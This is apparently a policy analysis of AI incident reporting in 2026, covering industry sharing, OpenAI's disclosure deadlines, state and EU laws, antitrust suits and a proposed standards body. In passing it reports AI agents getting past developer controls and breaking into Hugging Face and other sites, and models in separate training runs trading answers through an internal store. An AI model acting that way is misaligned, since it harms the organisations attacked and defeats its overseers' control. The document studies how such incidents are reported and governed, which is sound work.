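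The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement set no limits on how the government could use what companies report. An official review of the break-in made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted. They include exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses, but also considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence in a prosecution will have lawyers write it, and other developers will learn less from it. The government hasn't published a draft law or a starting date, so it could still limit how reports are used.

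### What a full account would give away

In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, models in separate training runs used an internal software store to exchange questions and answers. To check for the same weakness, a rival would need to know how OpenAI connects its training systems, but those details could also help the rival improve its own training.

A report might also describe a weakness in another company's software that the company hasn't fixed yet. OpenAI says that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details about an incident. These are good reasons for a short delay, but developers can also use them as an excuse for a long one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is justified.

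The Frontier Model Forum tries to protect secrets by letting members use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as testing models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns from a safety warning how a rival's agent became so capable can't forget it when she goes back to ordinary product work.

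### Where the reports go

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share three types of information: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it doesn't describe any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found that the details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear. A supplier's faulty test, like Irregular's, doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

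On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for publicly reporting cases in which a model misbehaved. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues disagree.

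Twelve business days would be a big improvement. Of the six cases OpenAI published that day, one came out 38 days after OpenAI discovered it and another 69 days after. For the case of the model that cited its own upload, the delay was 114 days. OpenAI now also publishes reports before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which should give rivals more time to act.

But the slower track will generally apply to complex cases involving other organisations, which would probably have included the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian website. OpenAI has therefore made its firmest promises about less serious failures. It can also change its deadlines at any time, and no other developer has to follow them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

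Legal deadlines can be shorter, but the reports go to officials. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for an initial report, depending on the type of harm.

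| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | How fast | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Six member companies | No public deadline | Yes, if they are members |
| OpenAI's own reports | Misbehaviour by its models | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | A state office | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only in anonymous yearly summaries |
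| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Serious safety incidents | A state office | 72 hours | Not routinely |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days at first | Not routinely |

A regulator could still warn other developers about a danger described in one of these reports. But it would have to decide that the warning mattered, remove the confidential details and send it to the right people, and none of these laws makes that routine.

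### Why California didn't require a report on Hugging Face

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The likely reason is how the law defines an incident. Most of its triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

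Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its models reached only limited private data. The break-in may still have shown a greater risk of catastrophe, since agents had got past OpenAI's controls and attacked another company. But a company deciding whether it must report has good reason to read a vague condition narrowly, and in this case the officials agreed that no report was due.

The EU did better in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI notified EU authorities. But GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the German wiki, which was full of agents' posts, doesn't fit cleanly into either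 category.

### What would it cost to close the gaps?

All seven of GovAI's proposals would burden developers or governments in some way, and some would also reduce AI users' privacy.

| Proposal | What it could achieve | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Warnings before anyone is harmed | Many more reports to write and read |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Reports of failures like those of 2026 | Officials learn about unreleased models |
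| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Explanations that don't rely on the company's word | Weeks of staff time and access to secrets |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Victims know whom to contact | Technical work and some loss of privacy |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Evidence of old failures survives | Storage, and more private data to protect |
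| Test a safe harbour for early, candid reports | Less fear of liability | Some failures may go unpunished |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Repairs at the developer and at its rivals | Inspectors, and less secrecy about methods |

Near misses would probably add the most paperwork. Anthropic searched its records and found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If one in 10,000 of those (a made-up proportion) had counted as a near miss, the company would have had to file 920 reports. At one working day each, that is about a year's work for four people. A large developer could easily afford that, but regulators would have to read a similar number of reports from every other company too.

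The Frontier Model Forum uses this problem to argue for narrow legal definitions. It says that broad ones would bury the important reports and that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses. It also warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable explanations. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow definitions, but their point about volume is still a good one.

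Regulators could combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. A law could require a brief notice whenever an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation, even if nobody is hurt, and allow the full explanation to follow later. Lesser near misses could be left to voluntary sharing. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without producing hundreds of reports about harmless events.

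Congress could also replace some state rules. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill that would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but whether they learned from each other's incidents would depend on what the government did with the reports.

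### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to produce less or improve more slowly can leave customers with a worse deal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

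The lawsuit relies heavily on the public support that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all gave Amodei's essay on 12 September. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement to slow development, and that slower development makes subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also claim that talks began months earlier and point to a July statement by senior staff at several developers (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

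The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together for safety, but not to a company doing so by itself or to companies asking the government for new rules or an exemption. Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since new models kept coming out afterwards. Private messages, if there are any, could be stronger evidence.

The companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, the day after the filing. Even if they win, a lawsuit like this may discourage them from talking to each other. Successful plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and a company's lawyers may prefer to cancel a safety meeting rather than accept a small chance of paying that much.

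Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Three days later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety.

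Both views make sense if they are about different conversations. A developer that tells its rivals how an agent escaped isn't restricting what anyone sells. An agreement not to release a stronger model before a set date is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and Pachocki's shared limits on capability would be an agreement of this kind.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect developers that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill covers sharing information, so it would do little to protect developers that agree to slow down. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter, but any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

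The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for regular meetings where developers could discuss failures with the government's approval. But the accord can't make anyone report a failure, and it doesn't change antitrust law. Customers could still sue over a deal that companies reached at one of the meetings. A promise by government lawyers not to bring a case wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, so fully protecting the companies would probably require an act of Congress.

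### A standards body and a pilot scheme

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set rules for themselves. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were planning a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

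SAFA would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside tests before release and accredit independent auditors, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Common rules would help because each developer now decides for itself what counts as an incident. Google thought that break-ins without damage didn't need disclosure and stayed silent for seven weeks, and OpenAI thought the wiki didn't need disclosure either.

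In late September the planners had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. They didn't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to those developers if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to smaller competitors. SAFA might help to avoid antitrust complaints, but it could also attract them if large companies write standards that their rivals can't afford to meet.

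According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Hassabis suggested in July that such a body could resemble FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. But American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises. Hassabis wanted US backing for his version too. Without that backing, a SAFA would have no way to discipline a developer that left, and Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

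Governments have discussed a separate scheme. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, described an online meeting of national leaders hosted by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president. He suggested that interested countries start with a pilot to develop and test secure ways of sharing information about AI incidents, including near misses.

The pilot was then only a suggestion, with no announced members or starting date. Leaders from 21 countries, and later nine more, had signed the call for controls on frontier AI that led to the meeting. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the United States and China had not signed. Most frontier developers are based in those two countries. The pilot could still collect reports from organisations that use these developers' models or fall victim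 to them, as Australia's government did.

### Private warnings or public ones?

A private warning can be quicker and more detailed than a public one. Developers can tell a rival exactly where to look without also telling criminals, and they have less reason to fear bad publicity. Irregular privately warned OpenAI two days after Anthropic reported the open connection.

A company can ignore a private warning without anyone else knowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all belonged to the Forum's sharing scheme, yet Claude's first break-in went undetected for months and Google's case stayed out of public view. The Forum may have passed on useful warnings that outsiders never heard about, but in their public accounts, Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting its search, and OpenAI credits a notice from Irregular.

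Public disclosure also reaches companies outside the club, and it lets customers, journalists and regulators ask every other developer whether it has checked for the same fault. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic's search, even though it gave few technical details. Anthropic was probably more willing to look than most developers, and one that would rather not know may need more pressure than a blog post before it looks.

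In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA removes names and publishes the reports, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Even with the company's name removed, readers could often guess which one had an unreleased model that attacked a particular kind of target.

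A developer could send rivals a confidential technical warning within days and publish a less detailed account once any weaknesses were fixed. Somebody would still have to check that the rivals had acted. The nuclear institute's inspectors do this at power plants, backed by a regulator that can close a plant. SAFA's auditors might one day do the same for AI developers, but only if the companies let them in and give them rules to enforce.
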